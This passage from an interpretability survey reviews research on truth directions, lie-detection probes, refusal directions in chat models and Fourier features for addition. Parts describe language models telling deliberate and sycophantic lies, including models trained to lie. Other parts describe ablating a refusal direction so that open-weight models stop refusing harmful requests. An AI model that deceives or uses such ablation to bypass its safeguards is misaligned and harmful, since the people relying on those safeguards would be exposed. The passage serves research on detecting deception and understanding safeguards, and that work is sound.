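Suppose PD is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and the intervention raises PD for false statements to 0.4. The NIE is then 1.2/1.6 = 0.75, so the intervention closed three quarters of the gap. An NIE of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and an NIE of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones.

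The table gives the NIE for turning false translations into true ones. None of the directions came from translations.

| Training data for the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
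| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

When both methods were trained on cities, the difference of means was about six times as effective as logistic regression in the 13-billion-parameter model, although the two classified the translations about equally well. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression trained on cities did slightly better at turning true statements into false ones (0.99 against 0.89).

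### Why a classifier can miss the model's own direction

Marks and Tegmark explain the gap with a case where the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not perpendicular to it. Cancelling out the unrelated feature makes a classifier more accurate but tilts its direction away from the truth direction.

A small example shows how large the tilt can be. Suppose false statements have the average activation (−1, 0) and true ones (1, 0), so the difference of means is δ = (2, 0). Within each class, the activations vary with the covariance matrix

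Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

The first entry has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and they tend to rise and fall together. This would happen if another feature, perhaps the sentence's formality, added equally to both entries and the first also had its own noise.

Marks and Tegmark prove that if both classes have a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same covariance, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹δ, given enough data. Here

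Σ⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]], so Σ⁻¹δ = (2, −2)

The classifier's direction is (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the difference of means, (1, 0). The classifier subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels formality because formality adds equally to both. Along (1, 0), the class averages are 2 apart and the standard deviation is √2, which allows 76% accuracy. Along (1, −1), the averages are also 2 apart, but the standard deviation is only 1, which allows 84%.

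The classifier's direction is worse for steering than the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it raised the average false statement's probe score to that of the average true one. For the difference of means, this takes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), the average true activation. For the classifier, it means adding (1, −1), which gives (0, −1). The classifier scores that point as highly as the average true activation. But if the later layers read truth from the first entry, the statement has moved only halfway from false to true, and the intervention has also changed the second entry unnecessarily.

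The mass-mean probe classifies new examples from the same source as its training data with the corrected direction Σ⁻¹δ. It uses the plain difference δ for interventions and for other datasets, where the unrelated features may vary differently.

The example assumes that the model reads truth along δ, which researchers usually can't check. Nora Belrose proved in a blog post for the research group EleutherAI that the difference of means is the safest choice when researchers don't know what the model reads. The proof assumes that the model reads its concept as a weighted sum β · x plus a constant, with unknown weights β, and that this sum predicts the researchers' labels better than any constant guess.

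First, β · δ must be positive. Otherwise, the sum would on average be no higher for true statements than for false ones. For the usual loss functions, a constant guess equal to the sum's overall average would then give a loss at least as low, which contradicts the assumption.

The second step is to choose a direction for steering. The condition on β doesn't constrain the part of a direction that is perpendicular to δ. If the steering direction has such a part, β could point strongly against it, and the intervention would push the model the wrong way. In the example, a model with β = (1, 2) satisfies the condition, because β · δ = 2. Adding the classifier's (1, −1) changes the model's reading by 1 − 2 = −1, so the researchers would have to subtract that direction to make true statements look more likely. Adding (2, 0) changes the reading by +2. Only steering along δ has the right sign for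 every β that meets the condition.

The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size, which could be tiny. It also no longer holds if later layers combine the activations in a more complicated way than a weighted sum. Still, it gives a reason for a pattern found elsewhere. Belrose points to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which also found the difference of means unusually robust for reading a concept when the data changed.

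### What else ends up in the direction

The main weakness of the difference of means is that it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. Suppose the true statements in the example were also one unit more formal, which adds (1, 1) to their average. The difference of means becomes (3, 1), and collecting more statements of the same kind won't correct it. A classifier has the same problem, since its direction moves from (1, −1) to (2, −1).

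The best defence is to add data in which the unwanted difference is reversed. Marks and Tegmark suggest that "The city of Beijing is in China" differs from a false version both in being true and in pairing two closely associated names. Among negated statements, the false ones pair the associated names. When the training data includes both kinds of statement, the association cancels out and truth remains. Adding negated statements about cities raised the NIE in the 13-billion-parameter model from 0.77 to 0.85. With number comparisons, however, adding "smaller than" statements cut the NIE from 0.71 to 0.26, although the resulting probe classified translations more accurately. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

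The last row of the table is harder to explain. A direction from text that was merely likely or unlikely, with no facts in it, had an NIE of 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model, almost as high as the direction from cities, yet it classified truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is due to the test set, since likelihood and truth almost coincide for Spanish translations. Belrose's theorem suggests another possible reason. If the quantity that the model uses as a measure of truth is also somewhat higher for likely text, steering along the likelihood direction will shift that quantity in the intended direction.

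In either case, a high NIE shows that moving activations along a direction changes the answer. It does not prove that the direction represents truth, because a direction for a correlated concept could have the same effect. Steering on negated translations would be a stricter test, because likelihood and truth conflict there.

### From one direction to two

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes fail on negated statements. They modelled the activation for a statement on a given topic as

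activation = topic average + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both cases. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P also does so for affirmative statements, but for negated ones it points the opposite way.

A difference of means on affirmative statements therefore gives t_G + t_P (times 2), while negated statements separate along t_G − t_P. The product of the two is

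(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

A probe trained only on affirmative statements also works on negated ones if t_G is longer than t_P. If the two are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements, and if t_P is longer, it gets them systematically wrong. A longer t_P could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probe accuracy fell below 50%. Training on both kinds of statement cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

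In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and values near 0 mean the probe ranks them in reverse. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in several other models, and it also held for German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or". However, the two directions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations.

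The researchers then took probes trained only on simple factual statements and tested them on lies that the model told in role-play, for example as an estate agent with a termite-infested house. Their own method, which uses t_G and adjusts for polarity, correctly classified 94% of 104 clear-cut replies. The difference of means reached 90%, again transferring better than logistic regression, which reached 79%. CCS reached 73%. This was the most encouraging result so far for a general lie detector.

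Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, later repeated the analysis at every layer of a similar model, whereas Bürger and colleagues had used only layer 12. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G dominated. As the formula predicts, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements between layers 4 and 10, and began to work on them in the middle layers.

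Marks and Tegmark's plots had shown the same sequence in Llama 2. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for the negated statements. The two directions were later at right angles, and finally the same. The two-dimensional account therefore seems to describe a stage of the computation. The model seems to start by computing something like association between the words, and only later computes whether the whole sentence is true.

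### Transfer across tasks

Both sets of experiments used short statements of well-known facts. Poulis and colleagues made the statements harder without changing the knowledge they require. For example, "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund" needs simple geography, but the model also has to count. For such statements and for arithmetic, truth became readable in much later layers than for plain facts, and probes trained on plain facts transferred poorly to them. Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed the truth direction. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), the gap between a single direction and a full linear probe widened as the share of facts that the model couldn't produce itself grew.

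Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, studied probes for a slightly different property, whether the model's own answer is correct. They trained a probe on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred among three general-knowledge datasets, but mostly failed to transfer between those and the biology or mathematics datasets. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Training on six datasets didn't produce a probe that worked well on the seventh. They concluded that there is no universal geometry of truth.

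*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reached a more moderate conclusion. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes transferred well between statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction or in ethics. They failed almost completely (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, where the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. But a probe trained on all these domains together did well on each.

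Ying and colleagues also dispute the evidence from angles between probes. The activations have 8,192 entries but vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so most of a probe's weights have almost no effect on its predictions but can make two similar probes look unrelated. When the researchers weighted each direction by how much the activations vary along it, the similarity of two probes predicted their transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, versus 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity).

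The two results are compatible. Ying and colleagues found a direction that works on every domain in its training data, while Azizian and colleagues found that such a direction can't be relied on for a new domain. A direction that works across domains also doesn't have to represent a single concept. Azizian and colleagues got about the same accuracy by adding up their separate probes as by training one probe on all the data, as one would expect if the probe trained on all the data combined several different directions.

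Intervention experiments support the same conclusion. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, but they suggest that the direction that predicts truth across the most domains may not be one the model uses. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

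### Conversations and deliberate deception

A lie detector has to work on conversations, where the position of the lie affects its accuracy. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes trained on single statements worked well on short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly when small talk followed the lie. Ending every conversation with a request to check it for lies restored much of the accuracy. An unrelated request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the problem was that the conversations ended differently.

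The direction can even reverse within a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on factual yes-no questions in Gemma 3 (27B). When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples, the false answers moved to the "factual" side of the probe. The probe may have tracked which answer was expected of the model, so they retrained it with opposite-day examples included. The new probe still worked on general science questions. But after a conversation in which the model appeared to claim consciousness or divine status, the answers to questions on that topic still switched sides. This happened even when the researchers replayed a script written by another model. The researchers suggest that the model's representations change with the role it is playing.

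Confounds are a severe problem in studies of deliberate deception, because honest and deceptive replies usually differ in more than honesty. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe that separated lies from honest answers perfectly, even when trained on history and tested on science or geography. The paper notes that the probe may have learned the prompt template, which differed between lies and honest answers in all three subjects. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) removes this confound by comparing lies with honest denials that use exactly the same words. A direction for what the model knows still separated the two in Llama and Mistral models. In a Qwen model it scored only 0.60, just above the paper's threshold, and it failed in Gemma. On lies that Gemma told under instruction, the direction was reversed, with a score of 0.28.

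The strictest tests use models that researchers have trained to lie. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 of these and checked from their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes that many earlier models fail such a check, which makes earlier results hard to interpret, whether positive or negative. Detectors worked better on more capable models in a test of 31 ordinary models that lied because a prompt led them to. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the 13 trained liars. Only a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well, with 82% accuracy (averaged over lies and honest answers), partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

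In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes one possible cause of such failures. Researchers often train detectors on lies that the model didn't come up with itself, and these may have different features from lies that it did. Better training data would address that, but even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that contains no falsehood. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some models can reliably mislead in this way.

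Bürger and colleagues' 94% came from one model and 26 scenarios, so it shouldn't be read as the accuracy of a general lie detector. The later studies don't show that the result was wrong, but they do show that a probe's accuracy depends heavily on how closely the lies it is tested on resemble its training data.

### The level of explanation

The work on truth provides causal evidence about one narrow behaviour, how Llama 2 models label simple factual statements as TRUE or FALSE. Marks and Tegmark predicted the labels, found the activations that affected them, and changed the labels by shifting those activations. There is little doubt that the model's answers depend on the direction, but because of the likelihood result, it is not certain which concept the direction represents.

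For most other behaviours in this section, the evidence is only predictive. Bürger and colleagues didn't intervene on their two directions and listed doing so as future work. Their role-play result shows that the activations contain information about lying, but not that the model uses that information when it lies.

No study in this section explains the algorithm the model uses, such as how it retrieves the fact that Chicago is in the United States and compares it with the claim it has just read. Patching shows that the model stores something important at the end of a statement, and comparing layers shows that what it stores changes from association to truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* goes a little further by tracing part of the signal to particular components inside the MLPs. Simple methods did recover every step of the algorithm in the grokking work.

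The methods behind these results are all simple in this report's sense, except Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network and CCS, neither of which needs a learned dictionary. Researchers could use these methods because they already had a concept in mind and could easily label thousands of examples.

Using a sparse autoencoder would not necessarily have made the results more reliable, because, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, sparse autoencoders also assume that a direction keeps its meaning throughout a conversation. If the representation of "factual" changes with the role the model is playing, a latent's label based on ordinary text could become wrong in the same way as a probe.

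## Refusal: contrast experiments on chat models

Chat models learn in training to decline some requests, usually with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Refusal is easier to study with contrasts than truth is, because researchers can collect hundreds of requests that a model refuses and hundreds that it answers, and the first words of a reply usually show whether the model refused.

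### A single direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a difference of means at every layer for each chat template token that follows the request. At these tokens, the model has read the whole request but hasn't begun its reply. A model with 32 layers and five such tokens has 160 candidate directions.

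They chose among the candidates using a separate set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, reused the procedure and give a formula for the score:

refusal score = log(total probability of first tokens that signal refusal) − log(total probability of all other first tokens)

If tokens such as "Sorry" have a total probability of 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If removing a candidate direction cuts that probability to 0.05, the score falls to −2.9. The score depends only on the model's prediction for the first token of its reply, so researchers can compare many candidates without generating full replies.

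In all 13 models, removing the chosen direction largely stopped refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. This shows that the safeguards in open-weight models are fragile.

Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary for refusal, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. The same researchers had found a few months earlier that a component can pass one test and fail the other.

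### The run-up in 2023

In December 2023, Arditi and Obeso described their first experiments in a blog post, *Refusal mechanisms*. They studied one model, Llama 2 7B, with 32 requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", which differed only in the object. Half named something dangerous and half named something harmless, like a pie or a teddy bear.

The experiments used patching, which here meant copying activations from a harmful request into the model's run on a harmless one. As expected, copying early activations at the object's position swapped the object, and copying late activations at the last position swapped the output. But copying a single activation in the early to middle layers, at a bracket in the chat template just after the request, made the model refuse to explain how to make "a pie or any other harmful or illegal item", even though it still identified the request as being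 about a pie.

Arditi and Obeso traced the signal to six attention heads. They computed the difference of means of each head's output, found that the six results were similar, and averaged them into one direction. Adding this direction induced refusal, and subtracting it suppressed refusal.

The heads failed the necessity test. In a comment under the post, Arditi reported that the model still strongly refused harmful requests when the researchers ablated all six, so other parts of the model could evidently trigger refusal too. The direction in the 2024 paper passed both tests, probably because all these parts write along it and ablating it at every layer removes it whatever its source. In another comment, Arditi argued that ablation suits refusal better than subtraction does, because the feature seems to be either on or off.

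The experiment that made the refusal direction well known was simple, but it followed earlier attempts. By 2024, the researchers knew from months of patching that the template tokens were a good place to look. They also built on steering methods that other groups published in 2023.

The post ended with the hypothesis that the model first represents the task, then computes from that representation whether the task is harmful, and finally writes a refusal if it is. On this account, the direction represented harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues were more cautious in the 2024 paper, which they presented as an existence proof and not as a study of the best way to find such a direction. They called it the refusal direction because of its effect, and noted that it might represent harm, danger or something without a simple description. Their causal evidence was strong, but they left largely unexplained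 how a model computes the direction from the words of a request and how the direction then leads to a refusal.

### Other languages and reasoning models

The direction computed from English requests also works in other languages, which suggests that it doesn't stand for something particular to English, such as the word "Sorry". Wang and colleagues translated the requests into 13 languages and removed the English direction while models from several families answered them. Refusals dropped sharply in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked just as widely, and the directions for different languages were nearly parallel.

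Yoruba is an exception, because the three main models complied with 57% to 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba even before any intervention, compared with less than 10% in English. Removing the English direction still raised the figure for Gemma 2 from 57% to 87%, so its refusals in Yoruba depended on the same direction. Wang and colleagues found that the models' activations often separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. The models therefore seem to use the same direction to refuse across languages, but to be worse at the earlier step of recognizing harm in some of them.

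Reasoning models are a harder test because they write a chain of thought before they reply, and can choose to refuse at any point in it. An ordinary chat model has to choose by the first word of its answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied four open models with 1,946 prompts. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five replies per chain, and scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

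In all four models, scores varied considerably less among replies that shared a chain of thought than among replies to the same prompt in general, so the reasoning does influence refusal. In the extreme case, if one chain always led to a score of 0 and another, equally common chain always led to 1, the standard deviation would be 0 within each chain but 0.5 for the prompt as a whole. In one model, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00.

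The researchers then computed the difference of means between refused and answered prompts and removed it. Compliance rose in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and performance on reasoning benchmarks typically fell by 5% to 30% of its original level. The direction still causally affects refusal in these models, but Yamaguchi and colleagues could not separate it cleanly from the models' other abilities. One likely reason is that once the model has written a sentence in its reasoning that points towards refusal, every later token can draw on that sentence.

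### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The 2024 contrast compared harmful requests that the model was about to refuse with harmless requests that it was not, so the difference of means mixed harmfulness with refusal.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They took activations at the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template, and checked whether each was closer to the average for refused harmful requests or the average for accepted harmless ones at that position.

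At the end of the request, activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the template, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse, though in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers. Leaving out the template tokens also lowered the refusal rate, for example from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, which fits the idea that much of the refusal signal forms at those tokens.

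Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference of means at each position. The resulting harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either could make models refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94%, and the refusal direction to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

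Since both directions can cause refusal, ordinary steering doesn't show that they represent different things. To separate them, the researchers added a question to each request, asking the model to reply "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A model that takes the request to be more harmful should move towards "Certainly", while one that is only inclined to refuse should stay with "No".

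| Request | Intervention | Usual answer | Answer after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | No | Moves towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Certainly | Moves towards "No" |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

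This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects how the model classifies a request. The results for the refusal direction are less clear because "No" is a typical refusal word, so a direction that promoted such words could hide a small effect on the classification. The safest conclusion is that the refusal direction acts mainly on the reply.

The three steps from 2023 hold up fairly well, but the original post probably mislabelled its direction. Arditi and Obeso found their signal at a bracket that belongs to the template, where refusal dominates, and not to the request. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. Their contrast experiment needed only averages, cosines and steering.

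### Many directions, one effect

A difference of means returns only one vector, so it cannot show whether other directions would have worked as well. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) instead used gradients to search for directions, adjusting each one until interventions along it had the desired effect. According to *Minionese* (2026), they found multi-dimensional cones of directions that all control refusal. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions with positive weights, such as 2r₁ + 3r₂. The direction from 2024 would then be one of many that work.

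Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, also disputed the single-direction account. They projected the activations of six models onto a few dimensions, partly with nonlinear methods, and concluded that refusal is nonlinear and differs between architectures and layers. Such projections show how activations are arranged but not which changes would alter the behaviour, so they are weaker evidence than the cones. The number of directions that matter may also depend on training, since *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to have several directions that can each sustain refusal.

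Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 categories of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories involved safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others covered requests that were incomplete, were beyond the model's abilities or treated it as a person. The refusal directions for different categories typically had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and safety categories resembled each other more than the rest.

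However, steering with these directions had nearly the same effect whichever one the researchers used. They tested 100 requests that a model should refuse and 100 harmless ones, chosen so that the unsteered model was right about half of each. Steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma 2 refuse at least 92% of each group. Refusal rates that high could hide differences between directions, but weaker steering also showed the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals. The directions did differ in the style of the responses they produced. The direction for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion, and the one for requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it isn't human.

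A small example shows how different directions could have the same effect. Suppose two categories and the harmless requests have the average activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the harmless average from the other two gives

(1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1)

These two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and both move an activation equally far from the harmless average. If that movement is what triggers refusal, either direction will steer the model equally well, and the remaining part of each direction can affect the style of the refusal. The three averages are at right angles to each other, so the similarity comes entirely from subtracting the same harmless average from the other two. Ten of the 11 categories in the study used a common set of harmless requests, which may account for some of the similarity between their directions.

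Removing a single category's direction stopped between 14% and 39% of Llama 3's refusals, measured across all the harmful requests it had refused. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 70%. In Gemma 2, removing a single category's direction stopped at most 14% of refusals, and removing the mixed direction stopped 81%. Many directions are therefore sufficient for refusal, but no single category's direction is necessary for refusal in general.

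Some of these figures are hard to reconcile with others in the paper. Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction made safety refusals collapse on their main test set, while other refusals continued at rates of roughly 30% to 50%. That agrees with the 2024 result, but one would expect removing the safety direction to stop more than 2% to 14% of refusals in the mixed set.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the comparison more tightly. They wrote sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt asks for information the model can't have, for example because the subject doesn't exist, and another asks for something unsafe or private. Each of these two has a control, a similar request that the model should answer. They kept the 213 sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended.

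Each kind of refusal now had its own harmless average, so the problem of the common subtraction didn't arise. The two directions were still fairly similar, with cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed best. The researchers also split each direction into a part along the line midway between the two and a part at right angles to it. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 (out of 1), which sounds like further evidence for a dominant common component. But these lengths follow directly from the cosines:

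length of the common part = √((1 + cosine)/2)

A cosine of 0.70 gives 0.92, but even a cosine of 0.5 would give 0.87, so the cosine better shows how much the two have in common.

A probe trained to separate unsafe requests from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge questions, but one trained on the knowledge questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on the unsafe requests. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the component shared by both kinds of refusal, while refusals for lack of knowledge rely more on their own signals.

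They describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", in which the model first commits to refusing and later layers supply the reason. Their evidence is that the two kinds of refusal separate sharply in the last layers along a direction specific to knowledge refusals. The order of events is less certain than the name implies. The gap in transfer between the probes is present from the early layers on, so some information about the reason is already there. The late separation also depends on the size of the activations, which usually grows from layer to layer. Steering raised refusal rates and changed the stated reasons, with a large effect in Llama and a small one in Gemma.

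The claim that a single direction controls refusal still holds, but in a narrower form. In ordinary chat models, refusals of harmful requests depend on a direction that can be found by subtraction, and this direction works across languages. Other directions can also control refusal, and this one doesn't account for every reason a model declines.

### What sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs added

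The later contrast experiments did not break the refusal direction into smaller parts, and they provided little evidence about what activates it. A learned dictionary is suited to both tasks.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used public SAEs to study Gemma 2 (2B) and Llama 3.1 (8B). They first computed a refusal direction as a difference of means, and in each layer kept the 10 latents whose directions were most similar to it. They then estimated how much each latent affected the first word of the reply, and selected the 20 with the largest effects. Without the similarity filter, the search often returned irrelevant latents. They regarded steering with the difference of means as the upper bound for how well any set of latents could control refusal.

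They repeated the search for seven kinds of harm. Seven latents in Gemma and 10 in Llama appeared every time, and the rest appeared for only some kinds. Suppressing the common latents stopped far more refusals than suppressing the specific ones, even for the kind of harm the specific latents were tied to. The researchers concluded that the common latents produce the refusal and that the specific ones represent particular dangers, such as violence or drugs, that trigger it.

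Yeo and colleagues tested this order by suppressing the harm latents and measuring the effect on the refusal latents. By their measure, the refusal latents lost about half their activity (0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama), while suppressing random latents had much less effect (0.05 and 0.19). The probability that the reply began with "I", as in "I cannot", also fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. Their SAE study was published in May 2025, two months before Zhao and colleagues used contrast experiments to report separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

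Joad and colleagues also used SAEs to examine their 11 categories. They scored each latent by how much more often it was active on harmful requests that the model refused than on harmless requests that it answered, so a latent active on 90% of the refused requests and 10% of the answered ones would score 0.8. The highest-scoring latents included a small core shared by many categories and a long tail specific to one or a few, such as a latent for legal disclaimers. Combinations of the top latents closely matched the directions from subtraction, with average cosines between 0.85 and 0.97. Steering with these combinations produced the same trade-off again. They had to leave out Qwen because they found no public SAE for that version of the model, although they had computed its refusal directions without difficulty.

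*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks a small model's refusal direction into several latents and finds that only one of them carries the direction's causal effect. That latent promotes the word "As" and its Chinese equivalent, presumably because the model's refusals begin with phrases like "As an AI". This supports the view that the direction mainly affects the wording of the reply, which is less than its name suggests. The same search found no comparable latent for the model's wrong answers.

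These SAE studies refined the 2024 account. They confirmed that a small set of common components controls whether a model refuses, and they added category-specific components and some of the upstream steps. They did not provide stronger control over refusal, and they often used the simple method as a starting point. For example, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the 2024 paper's procedure to choose the layer in which to look for refusal latents.

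Attribution graphs come closest to showing the computation behind a refusal. Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku trace a refusal from its opening "I" back to general features for harmful requests, and then to features for a specific danger. Anthropic's researchers suspect that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to a general feature for harmful requests. This would fit the SAE studies, which found both common and specific latents, and Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions vary with the kind of risk.

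The graphs can also fail to explain why a model refuses. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, examined a refused request in which the word "bomb" was spelled out letter by letter. The graph showed the model putting the letters together and activating features for bombs, then features for harmful requests. But the bomb feature was even more active on a harmless question that the model answered, so it could not by itself explain the refusal. When Chen and Lindsey set that feature aside and traced the harmful-request features further back, they mostly reached error nodes, which represent the parts of the computation that the dictionary did not capture.

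## Addition and emergent misalignment: behaviours explained by both routes

Most of the dictionary studies of refusal started from a direction that subtraction had already found. Addition and emergent misalignment allow a better comparison because different groups studied each of them at around the same time, some with learned dictionaries and some without. The comparison is still not controlled, since the groups used different models and read each other's papers.

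### Fourier features in pretrained models

The waves that Nanda and colleagues found in a one-layer network also appeared in ordinary language models. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of new questions correctly.

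The researchers converted the output of each MLP and attention module into a score for every possible answer from 0 to 520. Some modules raised the scores of all numbers of about the right size, while others raised the scores of all numbers with the right remainder when divided by a number such as 2. For 15 + 93, for example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. A Fourier transform of the scores had strong components that repeated about every 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 numbers, as well as slow waves with much longer periods. The slow waves place the answer near 108, and the fast ones separate 108 from its neighbours.

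To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the slow waves (periods above about 10) or the fast ones. The table gives the model's accuracy after each filter.

| Waves removed | From MLPs | From attention | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The MLPs therefore do nearly all the estimating, while attention and the MLPs both contribute to the remainders. The model's mistakes also fit this account. Removing the MLPs' slow waves led to answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit, while removing the fast waves from attention left most answers off by less than 6.

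The waves come from pretraining. When the researchers trained the same architecture on addition from scratch, it reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no sign of the fast waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. A smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch reached only 54%, but it got every test question right when they gave it a pretrained model's number embeddings and kept those fixed during training.

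The evidence was weaker for models without fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues found the same periods in GPT-J and Phi-2 but did not report filtering them out. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they could examine only the mistakes, all of which were off by a multiple of 10. Either fast waves or a missed carry would explain such errors.

### The number helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. They used all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

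They began with GPT-J's activations for single numbers. A Fourier transform had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, and the first principal component rose almost in a straight line with the number. They combined the two patterns in one formula:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The list in brackets has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle, and the matrix C turns them into an activation. For the number 17, the entries are 17 for the line, (−1, 0) for period 2, (−0.81, 0.59) for period 5, (−0.31, −0.95) for period 10 and (0.48, 0.88) for period 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found C by linear regression after reducing the activations to 100 principal components. They included period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10, so that choice was partly a guess.

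They tested the helix by patching. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation over that number with the helix's prediction for the right one, and measured how far the raw score of the right answer rose. They then repeated this with the real activation and with several other approximations. These are the results for GPT-J at the best layer:

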